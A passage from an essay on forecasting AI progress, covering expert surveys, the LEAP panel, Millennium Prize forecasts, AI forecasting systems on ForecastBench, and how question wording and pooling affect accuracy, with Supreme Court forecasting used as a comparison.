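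Forecasters on the website Metaculus also expected a longer wait. The median forecast for *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) was December 2035, though from only 17 forecasters. This question is narrower because it requires the AI to work independently and a mathematics journal to publish the proof.

### Did the older surveys do better?

In 2016, 352 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences estimated when AI would reach each of 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023) graded their median dates and found that six milestones had come earlier than forecast and six were late. The only result outside the experts' 90% range was that AI had still not beaten the best human players of the video game Angry Birds. The experts predicted that AI would write a good high-school history essay in 2023, and it did.

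The survey's organisers asked the same questions again in summer 2022, mostly of different researchers, and the forecasts were very inaccurate. Nine milestones came earlier than forecast and none came late. The experts had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening as early as they did. Some had already happened before the survey. AI had beaten champion poker players in 2019, for example, but the median expert expected this in 2027. ChatGPT was released three months after the survey ended and reached five more milestones, which the experts had expected to take between four and ten years.

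Alexander suspects that experts pick a number of years that sounds reasonable, regardless of when they are asked. The survey dates fit this. In 2016, the median date for 15 of the 32 milestones was exactly 2026, ten years ahead. In 2022, the median for 16 of them was exactly 2027, five years ahead. All six milestones reached earlier than the 2016 survey forecast were among those with a ten-year forecast. If round numbers explain much of the 2016 result, the survey's accuracy was partly a coincidence of timing.

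The wording of the questions also mattered a great deal. In the 2016 survey, the median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers was 2061, but the median date for automating every occupation was 2138.

Alexander's grading also came too early to include the largest errors. In 2016 the median expert expected AI to prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals in 2066. AI did so in 2026, 40 years early. The 2022 survey had moved the date to 2037, which was still 11 years too late. The 2016 experts were roughly right about the milestones due by 2023, but badly wrong about the hardest ones. Fifteen of the forecast dates fall in 2026, so a second grading would be a much better test.

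By contrast, a July 2021 review of 64 settled AI questions on Metaculus found weak and inconclusive signs that users had expected faster progress than occurred, according to Open Philanthropy (2023). Later comparisons suggest that the site's AI forecasts have some skill. Metaculus found that they clearly beat naive baselines, and Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions in which the site's forecasts beat a simple formula based on past frequencies. The advantage was about 30% smaller on the 56 AI questions (0.88 points) than on all questions (1.25 points), but the AI questions may have been harder.

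A forecaster who noticed in 2021 that forecasts leaned slightly towards fast progress, and corrected for it, would have done worse over the next five years. The same could happen to anyone who now adds a fixed amount to every AI forecast because recent ones were too low.

### Superforecasters, researchers and company leaders

Superforecasters earned that title mostly by predicting geopolitical events, and their forecasts about AI have often been the least accurate. In contests that the researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, they underestimated benchmark scores the most. Machine-learning researchers' forecasts were also too low at first, but their calibration had improved by the second year, while superforecasters' forecasts were still too low, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). Steinhardt's own forecasts and those of the Metaculus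 crowd were the best calibrated.

One plausible reason is that the status quo usually holds in geopolitics, so good forecasters learn to start from it. On AI benchmarks, that habit leads to the same mistake as the no-change rule. Nobody has tested this explanation, and superforecasters seem to be adjusting. In 2022 they gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would declare by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists, while experts gave 9%. By spring 2026 they expected faster progress than the experts on METR's measure, with a median date of 2028 for AI that succeeds at eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time, compared with 2030 for the experts.

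People who expect very rapid progress have had a mixed record. In the 2025 survey, respondents who expected machines to outperform human workers by 2030 forecast benchmarks slightly less accurately than those who expected this later, but the gap could be due to chance. Members of the AI Futures Project, who are well-known forecasters of rapid progress, did well on Cybench, but some of them overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified or RE-Bench, according to the project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Cotra overestimated nearly every benchmark score for 2025 but underestimated revenue, forecasting $17 billion, little more than half the actual figure.

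Leaders of AI companies have the most to gain from optimistic forecasts. Lawyers, who also have a stake in what they forecast, were too optimistic by about seven percentage points on average. Todd found that over 18 months company leaders were about the only group that expected faster progress than occurred, and only slightly faster. As a rule of thumb, Todd suggests that events these leaders predicted would happen in six months took six to 18 months.

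*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger, reports a worse record. In September 2026 it listed five settled forecasts, and only one had come true, which was that AI would win an olympiad gold medal by 2025. Company leaders made three of the wrong forecasts. Anthropic's Dario Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk predicted that it would be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and OpenAI's Sam Altman predicted that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

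The two verdicts are compatible, because a hit-or-miss grade treats a forecast that comes true a few months late the same as one that never comes true. The site also aims to log the loudest predictions, which are likely to be more extreme than average. However, Todd worked out the rule of thumb after seeing the results, and nobody has yet tested it on new forecasts.

The grading of *AI 2027* gives a rough check on the company leaders' forecasts, since its own were about as bullish. According to the AI Futures Project, progress on the quantities forecast in the scenario was running at about 65% of the predicted pace by early 2026, so events took about one and a half times as long as predicted. *AI 2027* forecast a best SWE-bench Verified score of 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. Its forecast for OpenAI's revenue was close, at $18 billion a year against an actual figure of about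 $20 billion. Todd cites a later update that puts the pace at 70% to 90%.

It is too early to judge the company leaders' boldest forecasts. Murphy and colleagues report that leaders of the main AI companies expect human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. Todd's rule implies that events can take up to three times as long as forecast, so a prediction made in 2025 for 2027 would become a range from 2027 to 2031. However, the rule is based on events a few months ahead. The leaders' errors over several years could be larger, or events could come sooner than they predicted.

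## When does combining forecasts of AI help?

Combining forecasts helps when the forecasters make different mistakes. In AI Digest's survey, some forecasts for FrontierMath were too low and others too high, so they offset each other. For Cybench, most respondents guessed too low and the median missed by 20 points, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* Averaging doesn't remove errors that most forecasters share, and such errors are common in forecasts of AI.

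### What averaging can remove

Suppose that n people forecast a benchmark score, and that each person's error has variance s² (the average squared error, if people guess too high as often as too low). Let r be the correlation between any two people's errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. The sum of the n errors then has variance ns² + n(n − 1)rs². The first term comes from each person's own error, and the second from the ways those errors overlap. Taking the average divides the sum by n and its variance by n², which gives

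variance of the average = s²(r + (1 − r)/n)

As n grows, (1 − r)/n shrinks towards zero but r stays the same. With r = 0.5, the average of a hundred forecasts has a variance of 0.505s², so averaging removes only about half of the variance. Averaging ten forecasts removes 45%. The table shows how much variance remains for groups of different sizes.

| Forecasters | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 |
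|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 20% | 36% | 60% | 92% |
| 20 | 5% | 24% | 53% | 91% |
| 100 | 1% | 21% | 51% | 90% |

This is the same problem that kept a head count of FantasySCOTUS players so far below what independent voters would have achieved.

The formula also assumes that the forecasters, as a group, don't lean too high or too low. If four people forecast a benchmark score of 40%, 50%, 60% and 70% and the actual score is 80%, their average forecast of 55% is 25 points too low. The individual forecasts are also off by 25 points on average, so combining them gains nothing. As with the pairs of attorneys who estimated jury awards, averaging helps most when the errors lie on opposite sides of the truth.

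Disagreement among forecasters gives some idea of how much error averaging can remove, because it reflects the errors they don't share. Shared errors show up only once the outcome is known, so forecasters who all agree may be accurate or may all be wrong for the same reason.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

LEAP is the largest regular attempt to combine expert forecasts of AI. Its first three surveys, in 2025, included 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The experts were 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Each monthly survey has five or six questions. For a yes-or-no question, panelists give a probability. For a numerical question, they usually give the values they think the result has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below.

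The headline figure is the median of the experts' forecasts, weighted to make the respondents resemble the people LEAP invited. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many members worry about risks from AI, made up 28% of respondents but 14% of those invited. Employees of leading AI companies made up 8% of respondents and 18% of those invited. Murphy and colleagues found that correcting for such imbalances barely changed the results.

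They also combine the experts' full ranges into one pooled distribution by fitting a curve to each person's three numbers and averaging the curves. Experts' uncertainty about their own forecasts accounts for 49% of the total variation in the pooled distribution, and disagreement between experts accounts for the other 51%.

Murphy and colleagues warn that averaging isn't necessarily the most accurate way to combine forecasts, and cite research showing that an average of well-calibrated forecasts is miscalibrated. Suppose the information everyone shares puts the probability of an event at 50%, and two forecasters each have a separate piece of evidence that raises it to 70%. Someone with both pieces would say about 84%, but the average of the two forecasts is still 70% because averaging doesn't add up the evidence behind them.

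Different kinds of experts make much the same forecasts. Murphy and colleagues compared the four groups of experts on every question that bears clearly on the pace of AI progress. Only 32 of the 408 comparisons (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. The groups are small, so the test could have missed modest differences. Still, an economist's forecast was about as likely to differ from another economist's as from a computer scientist's, so balancing a panel by profession probably does little to cancel its errors.

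Superforecasters were indistinguishable from experts on 69% of forecasts and expected less progress on most of the rest. For example, the median expert expected self-driving cars to provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips in 2030, while the median superforecaster expected 8%. The public expected less progress than the experts on 71% of forecasts. Combining the experts' forecasts with those of a group that expects less progress helps if the experts' forecasts are too high and hurts if they are too low. On FrontierMath, the public's median forecast for 2030 was 50% and the experts' was 75%, and the actual score passed both in 2026.

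In the eighth survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, experts and superforecasters both expected AI to have a larger impact on society by 2040 than they had nine months earlier, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. They rated the likely impact on a scale from 5 to 10, where 8 means a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 means one on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Among people who answered both times, the average rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. The public's average rose only from 7.18 to 7.25.

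The gap between experts and superforecasters on this question therefore halved. Asked when most panelists would agree that artificial general intelligence exists, assuming they ever do, experts gave a median of 2050 and superforecasters 2047. The two groups may be converging because they are learning from the same events, which is sensible, but it also means combining their forecasts now adds less than it did in 2025.

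### A test case from mathematics

LEAP's second survey asked how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027, 2030 and 2040. *Wave 2* (2025) summarizes answers collected from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public between 18 August and 15 September 2025.

| Forecast | By end of 2027 | By end of 2030 | By end of 2040 |
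|---|---|---|---|
| Median expert | 10% | 20% | 60% |
| Middle half of experts | 3% to 20% | 10% to 50% | 30% to 81% |
| Highest tenth of experts | 45% or more | 65% or more | 95% or more |

All the groups gave similar answers. For 2030, the median was 20.4% for experts and 20.5% for superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

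AI solved two of the problems within 15 months. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the one on the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. According to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026), about 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours, at an estimated cost of at least $10 million. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. The proof, found with the company's AI model Claude, is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*).

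LEAP's question resolves "yes" only if the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, reports a solution, so a proof alone is not enough. Dan Mayland, a professional superforecaster who also works on LEAP, read the institute's rules and found that it waits at least two years after publication before accepting a solution. He therefore gave only 2% for 2027, but 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. On this reading, the 2027 question will resolve "no", and the panel's low forecasts for that date will score well even though AI has found the proofs.

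The forecasts for 2030 are harder to judge because the median mixes beliefs about AI with beliefs about the institute's procedures. An expert would answer 20% if they gave AI a 20% chance of solving a problem in time and were sure the institute would recognize the solution. They would also answer 20% if they gave AI a 40% chance and the institute a 50% chance of acting by the deadline. Many panelists with low forecasts mentioned the two-year rule, and the institute took more than seven years to accept the only earlier solution.

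Other forecasts avoid most of this difficulty, and they were low too. In summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year, according to Alexander. The Metaculus user isinlor (2020) asked in *Next Millennium Prize Problem solved by AI* whether AI would solve the next problem, whenever that happened. The site's forecast in late 2025 was 38%. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, says that a week before the Riemann proof, forecasters still expected one in 2035.

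By then they had plenty of warning. On 6 October OpenAI had released 722 manuscripts, each solving a well-known open problem. Even so, the Riemann proof came as a huge surprise, writes the mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*

### Could pooling have helped?

Averaging the forecasts from LEAP's groups would have made almost no difference, because they were 20.4% and 20.5%. If the 2030 question resolves "yes", a 20% forecast will have a Brier score of 0.64 and Mayland's 40% forecast will have a score of 0.36 (lower is better).

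Pooling gives some protection against extreme individual forecasts. If one expert says 10%, another says 50%, and the event happens, their Brier scores are 0.81 and 0.25, an average of 0.53 (lower is better). The pooled forecast of 30% scores 0.49. But on a yes-or-no question, an average can never be better than the best forecast in it, because the outcome is either 0% or 100%, so the lowest or highest forecast is always closest.

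A quarter of the experts gave at least 50% for 2030, so a pool of only those experts would have done much better. In 2025, nobody could have identified them by their track record, because LEAP had only just begun. The superforecasters had a track record, mostly in geopolitics, but their median was the same as everybody else's. Choosing the optimistic experts now would repeat the mistake of picking the best FantasySCOTUS crowd after seeing the results.

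Sharing information might have done more than averaging. In January 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that the company was close to solving a Millennium problem and would do so within a year or a year and a half. Panelists with high forecasts often cited this statement. Those with low forecasts mostly didn't mention it, and some who did dismissed it as corporate talk. Mayland expected other forecasters to give it more weight and suspected that some had never seen it. Hassabis was about right on the date, although a rival company solved one first. Averaging gives equal weight to forecasters who have considered such a claim and those who have never heard it. If panelists had read each other's reasons and then forecast again, those who hadn't seen the statement could have decided whether to believe it.

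Many forecasts of AI have been wrong in the same direction, which is stronger evidence of bad forecasting than a single surprise, since events with a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty. Alexander says that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, although some experts dispute that this needs a special explanation. They have a point, because the errors are not independent, and ten misses may amount to only two or three separate mistakes.

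### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems can now produce general forecasts as good as those of the best humans, and much more cheaply. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes asking a system from the company FutureSearch whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. The system used several subagents to search the web, cited 212 sources and answered 7%. This took five minutes and cost $8. A system from another company, Preseen, gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%.

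The agreement is reassuring about the method, but it is weak evidence that the answer is right. All three could have relied on the same facts, such as the failure of past cold vaccines, and so could all be wrong.

The main test of such systems is ForecastBench, a forward test with 1,000 regularly updated questions, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024) reported that expert human forecasters beat the best language model in the first results. In October 2025 superforecasters were still ahead, with a Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101 for the best model, a gap that Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger called modest in *How well can large language models predict the future?*

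On a podcast, the statistician Nate Silver expected AI to need 10 to 15 years to match top forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two. It took about nine months. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system also ranked above them on questions from prediction markets, the first time any AI had done so. Half of the benchmark's questions come from markets and forecasting sites. The rest come from data series such as share prices, and AI systems had already matched superforecasters on those in May.

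The comparison has some weaknesses. "Indistinguishable" means that the data could not rule out equal accuracy, which is easier to achieve than a clear win. The superforecasters last answered questions in 2024, so the institute has to estimate statistically how they would do on newer ones. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving machines with people's past performance. The firm sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has a stake in the argument, but the institute concedes that its estimate gets less reliable with time and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

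A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's October 2025 post objected that the benchmark compares a single model's forecast with the median forecast of a crowd of superforecasters. The median already benefits from combining many forecasts, so a model that ties with it has probably beaten most of the individual superforecasters.

Forecasters on ForecastBench's market questions also receive the current market price, which gives them a simple rule to beat, much as court forecasters have to beat the rule of always predicting reversal. By 11 August 2026 the benchmark had tested 527 forecasters. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The copier line* that, of those with enough settled questions, 442 did worse than the price and none clearly did better. Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came closest. So although humans and machines tied on these questions, both added little or nothing to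 the price. The price is hard to beat because it combines the views of many traders.

*AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of 11 analyses by Metaculus, found that a team of the site's best human forecasters beat a team of the best bots in all four quarters it compared, from mid-2024 to mid-2025. In the site's spring 2026 Cup, a bot built on Claude 4.5 Sonnet ranked 33rd of 1,130 entrants, but only 54 entrants had answered more than three quarters of the questions, and it ranked 33rd among those too. By November, Alexander reported that AI forecasters equalled or beat the top humans in the Cup. Specialized systems were about six months ahead of general models such as ChatGPT.

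AI systems find it harder to answer conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens, such as a stock market crash if the Democrats win an election. Alexander says that when the institute tested this in about 2025, the AI systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement, but thought AI systems were still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions.

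Even a correct conditional forecast may not tell a policymaker what a decision would cause. For example, if a weak economy helps Democrats win, crashes may be more common after Democratic victories even if Democrats didn't cause any of them. The institute is studying such questions in *Freeciv*, a strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

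Mostly indirect evidence suggests that models from different companies often make similar errors. The four general models that forecast the Supreme Court's 2025 term came from four different companies, and as a group they predicted too many ideological splits. Developers of forecasting bots also choose models partly for their differences. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, the developer of one leading open-source bot added xAI's Grok because its errors were less correlated with those of the other models, and Mantic added Grok and a model it had trained itself for the same reason.

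A weaker forecaster can improve a group if its errors are only weakly correlated with the others'. If three models' errors each have a variance of 100 and a pairwise correlation of 0.9, the error of their average has a variance of 93, barely better than one model alone. Adding a fourth model with an error variance of 144, but a correlation of only 0.3 with the others, cuts the variance of the average to 75, even though the fourth model is the worst of the four.

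Asking one model to play several characters seems to help much less. Metaculus found little or no improvement in two small tests, as the formula would predict if the characters share the underlying model's errors. Even so, 86% of the prize-winning bots in its autumn 2025 tournament combined several runs, though the survey that found this cannot separate the effect of combining from the winners' other advantages.

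Human and AI forecasts may also become more alike. In an experiment with 991 people, those who had help from an AI model forecast 24% to 28% more accurately. But if most human forecasters consult the same few models, averaging human and AI forecasts will remove fewer errors.

### How to build a better group

Selecting people by their record is the best-supported method in court forecasting, where a few proven players did much better than a simple majority vote of all players. For AI, the record should come from AI questions. Superforecasters had succeeded in geopolitics, but they gave the lowest forecasts of AI progress in the 2022 tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to identify LEAP's most accurate panelists as questions settle, but this will be slow because many of the roughly 200 questions from three years of monthly surveys won't settle until 2030 or 2040.

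Until then, it makes more sense to choose forecasters who use different information and methods than to add more people from the same circles. LEAP's results suggest that job titles are a poor guide to such differences. A group might include someone who follows the AI laboratories closely, someone who knows the rules for resolving the question, an AI system and a trend line calculated by formula. The trend line will sometimes be badly wrong, but it doesn't depend on what the others find plausible.

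A published forecast should also give the spread. "Experts say 20%" is a poor summary of the answers to LEAP's Millennium question for 2030, when a quarter of the experts said 10% or less and another quarter said 50% or more. A mathematics department or funding agency might reasonably have ignored the possibility if it saw only the median, but the spread would have given it reason to make a contingency plan. Even the spread understates the uncertainty, because it leaves out any error the whole panel shares. One rough correction is to widen the range according to how far the panel's earlier medians on AI questions fell from the results.

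## How narrow should a forecasting question be?

Each Supreme Court ruling settles several questions at once. The broadest is who won, which forecasters record as "affirm" or "reverse". Narrower ones are the size of the majority, how each justice voted and the legal reason the majority gave. A forecast can be right on a broad question and wrong on a narrower one.

In *Chatrie v. United States*, the case about phone-location warrants, three legal AI products predicted the right winner, but none predicted the 6–3 vote. Two predicted the same vote from each justice but disagreed about Justice Alito's reasons, according to the National Law Review. One expected him to say that Chatrie had no protected privacy interest in the data, and the other that the warrant was reasonable. The appeals judges had also agreed more on the outcome than on the reasons. Fourteen of the fifteen voted against Chatrie,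 but they split seven to seven on whether the police had carried out a search, with the chief judge leaving that question open.

Who wins can also depend on the legal ground for the decision. Stiglitz cites *NRC v. Texas* (2025), in which a lower court had struck down an action of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Justice Kavanaugh's majority opinion held that the challenger had no right to judicial review under the relevant statute, so the agency won. Justices Alito and Thomas would have reached the merits and ruled against it. A forecaster who reasoned only from the conservative justices' distrust of federal agencies would probably have picked the wrong side. The people who tested the three products on *Chatrie* allowed for this by telling each one to address standing and jurisdiction (whether the Court may hear the case at all) first.

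### Why the leader changes with the level

In 2002 the experts predicted slightly more votes correctly than the model, 67.9% to 66.7%, but far fewer case outcomes, 59.1% to 75.0%. In OT2024 the FantasySCOTUS crowd beat Stiglitz's model on votes, 81% to 74%, but trailed it on cases, 76% to 82%. The OT2024 gap on cases is small enough to be luck, but a reversal like this can happen without luck, because only some wrong vote predictions change the predicted outcome of a case.

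Suppose the Court reverses 5–4, with Justices A to E in the majority and F to I in dissent. The table shows four forecasts of that case.

| Forecaster's mistakes | Votes right | Predicted result | Winner right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puts F, G, H and I in the majority | 5 of 9 | 9–0 reversal | Yes |
| Puts F in the majority | 8 of 9 | 6–3 reversal | Yes |
| Puts E in dissent | 8 of 9 | 5–4 affirmance | No |
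| Puts E in dissent and F in the majority | 7 of 9 | 5–4 reversal | Yes |

The least accurate forecast of the votes predicts the right winner, while one of the two most accurate predicts the wrong one. A forecast names the right winner if it places at least five justices on the winning side, even if some of them actually dissented. When the Court is unanimous, a forecaster can therefore misplace four justices and still predict the winner.

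Stiglitz's figures by size of majority fit this. In the 23 unanimous cases, the model got about 52 votes wrong but only three to five outcomes. In the ten 7–2 cases, it got about 30 votes and four outcomes wrong. Accuracy also varied by subject. In civil rights cases, the model predicted 75% of votes correctly and the winner in all eight cases, while in criminal procedure it predicted 69% of votes correctly and the winner in only six of ten cases.

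A forecaster's accuracy on votes can differ greatly from their accuracy on cases when one justice decides the outcome. Suppose that in every case four justices are sure to reverse, four are sure to affirm and the ninth decides. One forecaster always gets the eight safe votes right and flips a coin for the ninth, which gives an average of 94% of votes and 50% of cases. Another predicts the ninth vote correctly 80% of the time but always gets one justice in each bloc wrong. Those two errors cancel out, so this forecaster gets 80% of cases right but only 76% of votes. A litigant should hire the second forecaster, but a league that awards points for votes would rank the first one higher.

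### When the parts add up to a better forecast

Most court models forecast each justice's vote and then count the votes. This helps because there are about nine times as many votes as cases to learn from, and the rule for combining votes is known for certain (five votes win).

The gain from adding up predicted votes is still much smaller than one might hope. *Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court of the United States* (2014) describes a model that forecast about 7,700 cases from 1953 to 2013 and got 70.9% of votes and 69.7% of cases right. If its errors on the nine votes in each case had been unrelated, the majority of its predicted votes would have named the winner 91% of the time. Adding up the votes gained nothing, presumably because when the model was wrong about one justice, it was usually wrong about several.

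Forecasting a whole outcome directly can be more accurate than building the forecast from its parts. Without data from the oral arguments, Stiglitz's model predicted the justices' votes five percentage points more accurately than the rule that the Court always reverses, but it picked the winner in one fewer case. The rule ignores the individual justices and relies on the Court's tendency to reverse, which a model that looks only at the parts can miss.

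Splitting a question also introduces errors. Separate estimates of the ways an event could happen tend to add up to too much, as they did for the attorneys in Fox and Birke's studies. When an event needs several things to happen together, the combined estimate is usually too low. If a forecaster gives three necessary steps 50% each and the true chance of each is 70%, multiplying them gives 12.5% instead of 34%. Each step was too low by a factor of 1.4, and the product is too low by a factor of 2.7. Multiplying is also wrong if the steps tend to happen together, as advances in AI often do when a new model comes out.

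Splitting a question into parts helps when forecasters know more about the parts than about the whole, when their errors on the parts point in different directions, and when everybody agrees on how to combine the parts. AI forecasts often don't meet the last two conditions. Forecasters have underestimated results on many benchmarks at the same time, and there is no equivalent of the five-vote rule for deciding which abilities add up to "human-level AI".

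### Four kinds of AI question

LEAP has asked about AI progress at very different levels of detail, as this table of its experts' median answers shows. The figures in the last row are averages.

| Question | What settles it | Experts' answer |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026 | The score | 14% |
| Date when AI manages eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time | METR's measurements | 2030 |
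| Whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) will exist before 2100 | Whether most panelists agree that it does | 80% |
| Whether progress to the end of 2030 will be slow, moderate or rapid | The share of panelists choosing each | 28% slow, 23% rapid |

The benchmark question is the easiest to settle but covers the least, since the hard set had only 15 problems. METR's time horizon is a better guide to practical work, though it covers only software. It is also clear enough to reveal real disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the public's median date for eight-hour tasks is 2037, while the experts' is 2030.

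Most people want to know whether we will have AGI by 2030, but nobody could settle that question as worded. The institute's version requires a commercially available system that does better than 90% of professionals in every mostly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job. The system may cost no more than five times as much as human labour. Even this careful definition is not stated consistently. A footnote to the same announcement describes the bar as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical tasks, which is harder than beating 90% of professionals.

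The experts' median date of 2050 for AGI assumes that it arrives before 2100, which they considered 80% likely. On the same assumption, they gave a 25% chance that it would arrive by 2039. Together, these figures imply a chance of roughly 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050. It would therefore be easy, but wrong, to report that experts expect AGI in 2050.

Answers to broad questions also depend on wording. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for automating every task and 2116 for automating every occupation. The 2016 survey also found a gap between the two. The organisers were surprised, since an occupation is more or less a set of tasks, and could not say how much of the gap came from the wording. The occupation version also asked about particular jobs before it asked about all of them, and only the task version told people to assume that science would continue without major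 disruption.

### The dispute over three scenarios

LEAP's scenario question drew the sharpest criticism. Murphy and colleagues gave panelists descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours. It can make a three-minute song as good as a major label's, book a family's week-long holiday and, through household robots, load a dishwasher in some homes. Panelists predicted what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched what had happened.

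Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that the slowest scenario already assumed a great deal of progress and that respondents could not choose "none of these", so someone who expected AI to stall had to pick the same answer as someone who expected everything in that scenario. Bouchard also feared anchoring, where the options pull people's estimates towards them.

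Connacher Murphy, a co-author of the panel's report, replied that "best matching" covers outcomes slower than the slow scenario and faster than the rapid one. More scenarios would have lengthened an already long survey, and people answer long surveys less carefully. Murphy added that the panel's survey includes many other questions that allow for very little progress, and that some panelists thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a large grant to the institute, made a similar point about the other questions and doubted that the framing had much effect.

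Every outcome has a best match, as Murphy says, but the answer "slow" tells a reader little, because it includes both stagnation and an AI that does half of all day-long freelance coding jobs. The scenarios also combine abilities that have since advanced at different rates. In the slow scenario, AI seldom finds new solutions to difficult problems. AI went far past that in mathematics in 2026, yet Ajeya Cotra's review of progress that August found it still in doubt whether AI could plan a children's party. A panelist in 2030 may have to weigh a proof of the Riemann hypothesis against a robot that cannot load a dishwasher, and the question gives no rule for doing so. To measure how strong the anchoring was, the institute would have to give half the panel a different set of scenarios.

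Bouchard also objected to how the institute interpreted the numbers, and the institute changed its report. The report had said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress, but panelists had predicted the share of the panel that would choose the rapid scenario, not its probability. Suppose a panelist thinks rapid progress has a 25% chance, and that 90% of the panel will choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% will if it doesn't. The panelist's expected share is 0.25 × 90% + 0.75 × 10% = 30%. A colleague who is certain that progress will be mixed, and that 30% of the panel will call it rapid, would give the same answer despite seeing no chance of rapid progress. The report now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

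The design was awkward because the institute needed something it could score, and it can score a vote in 2030 but not a panelist's private opinion that progress was "rapid". Adding one question, so that forecasters gave both the probability of each scenario and the expected vote, would have avoided the confusion.

Scenarios like these may be more useful as conditions than as forecasts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, panelists estimated yearly deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050. Their median estimate was 1.65 million if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid, compared with about 2.5 million in 2023. Such estimates can be combined into a single forecast by multiplying each by the probability of its scenario and adding the results. The 23% and 28% are shares of a vote, so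 they cannot be used as those probabilities.

### What a narrow question can miss

The narrowest question is not necessarily the best one. When Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark, launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6% on a revised version by September 2026. A 2025 forecast that AI would pass 90% by the end of 2026 would therefore have been verifiably correct. But the same article reports that Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning that scores are now too high to measure further progress.

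Two months later Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own staff's work, and no model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that in research tasks the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% against the standard, 17 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks, so even a perfect forecast of the index would not have predicted that gap.

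The benchmark had some value as a measure of mathematics, and AI was settling famous mathematical problems in the same months. But it would be a mistake to read a mathematics score as a forecast of office work. Epoch AI's work test is also limited, because it covers one organisation's tasks and its graders marked the answers by hand. An employer with lower standards might have passed some of the models. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level in analysing a data centre.

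### How the rules decide the answer

Resolution criteria can matter as much as the event. Under the ruling in *Chatrie*, "Will the Court reverse?" resolves "yes" and "Will the Court ban these warrants?" resolves "no." People might have disagreed about how to resolve a contract on whether the Court would "side with Chatrie on privacy."

The same is true of METR's time horizon. The Mythos preview's result of 3 hours and 6 minutes would have settled "Will the record pass three hours by the end of 2026?" before the panel's survey closed. If the criteria had counted only models on general sale, the preview might not have qualified and the question could have stayed open. A threshold of 3.4 hours, the experts' median, would also have left it open. Alexander complains that prediction markets are always "gaming resolution criteria", and a forecaster who reads the rules closely can beat one who understands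 the subject better.

### Rewriting a vague question

"Will AI be able to do a research analyst's job by the end of 2028?" sounds clear until someone has to settle it. Three narrower questions would cover much of it, all with a deadline of 31 December 2028 and all limited to models on general sale:

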